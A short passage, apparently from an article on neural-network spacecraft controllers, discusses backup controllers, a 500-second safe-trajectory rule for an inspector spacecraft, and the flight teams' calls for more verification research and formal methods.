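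Longer missions would also need a more capable backup. InnoCube could safely do nothing after a fault, and Astrobee could hold its position in a cabin with people nearby. An inspector close to another spacecraft could safely do nothing only if it was already on a path that would miss that spacecraft, and the 500-second rule guarantees such a path for just over eight minutes. If the inspector lost contact with the ground for longer than that, it would need a backup controller that could move it away and keep it away.

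Both flight teams say that verification needs more research. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that their learned controller lacks the formal guarantees available for conventional ones, and Djebko and colleagues want formal methods to complement the Safety Cage. The Würzburg team next plans a longer experiment in which the network also controls the magnetic coils.
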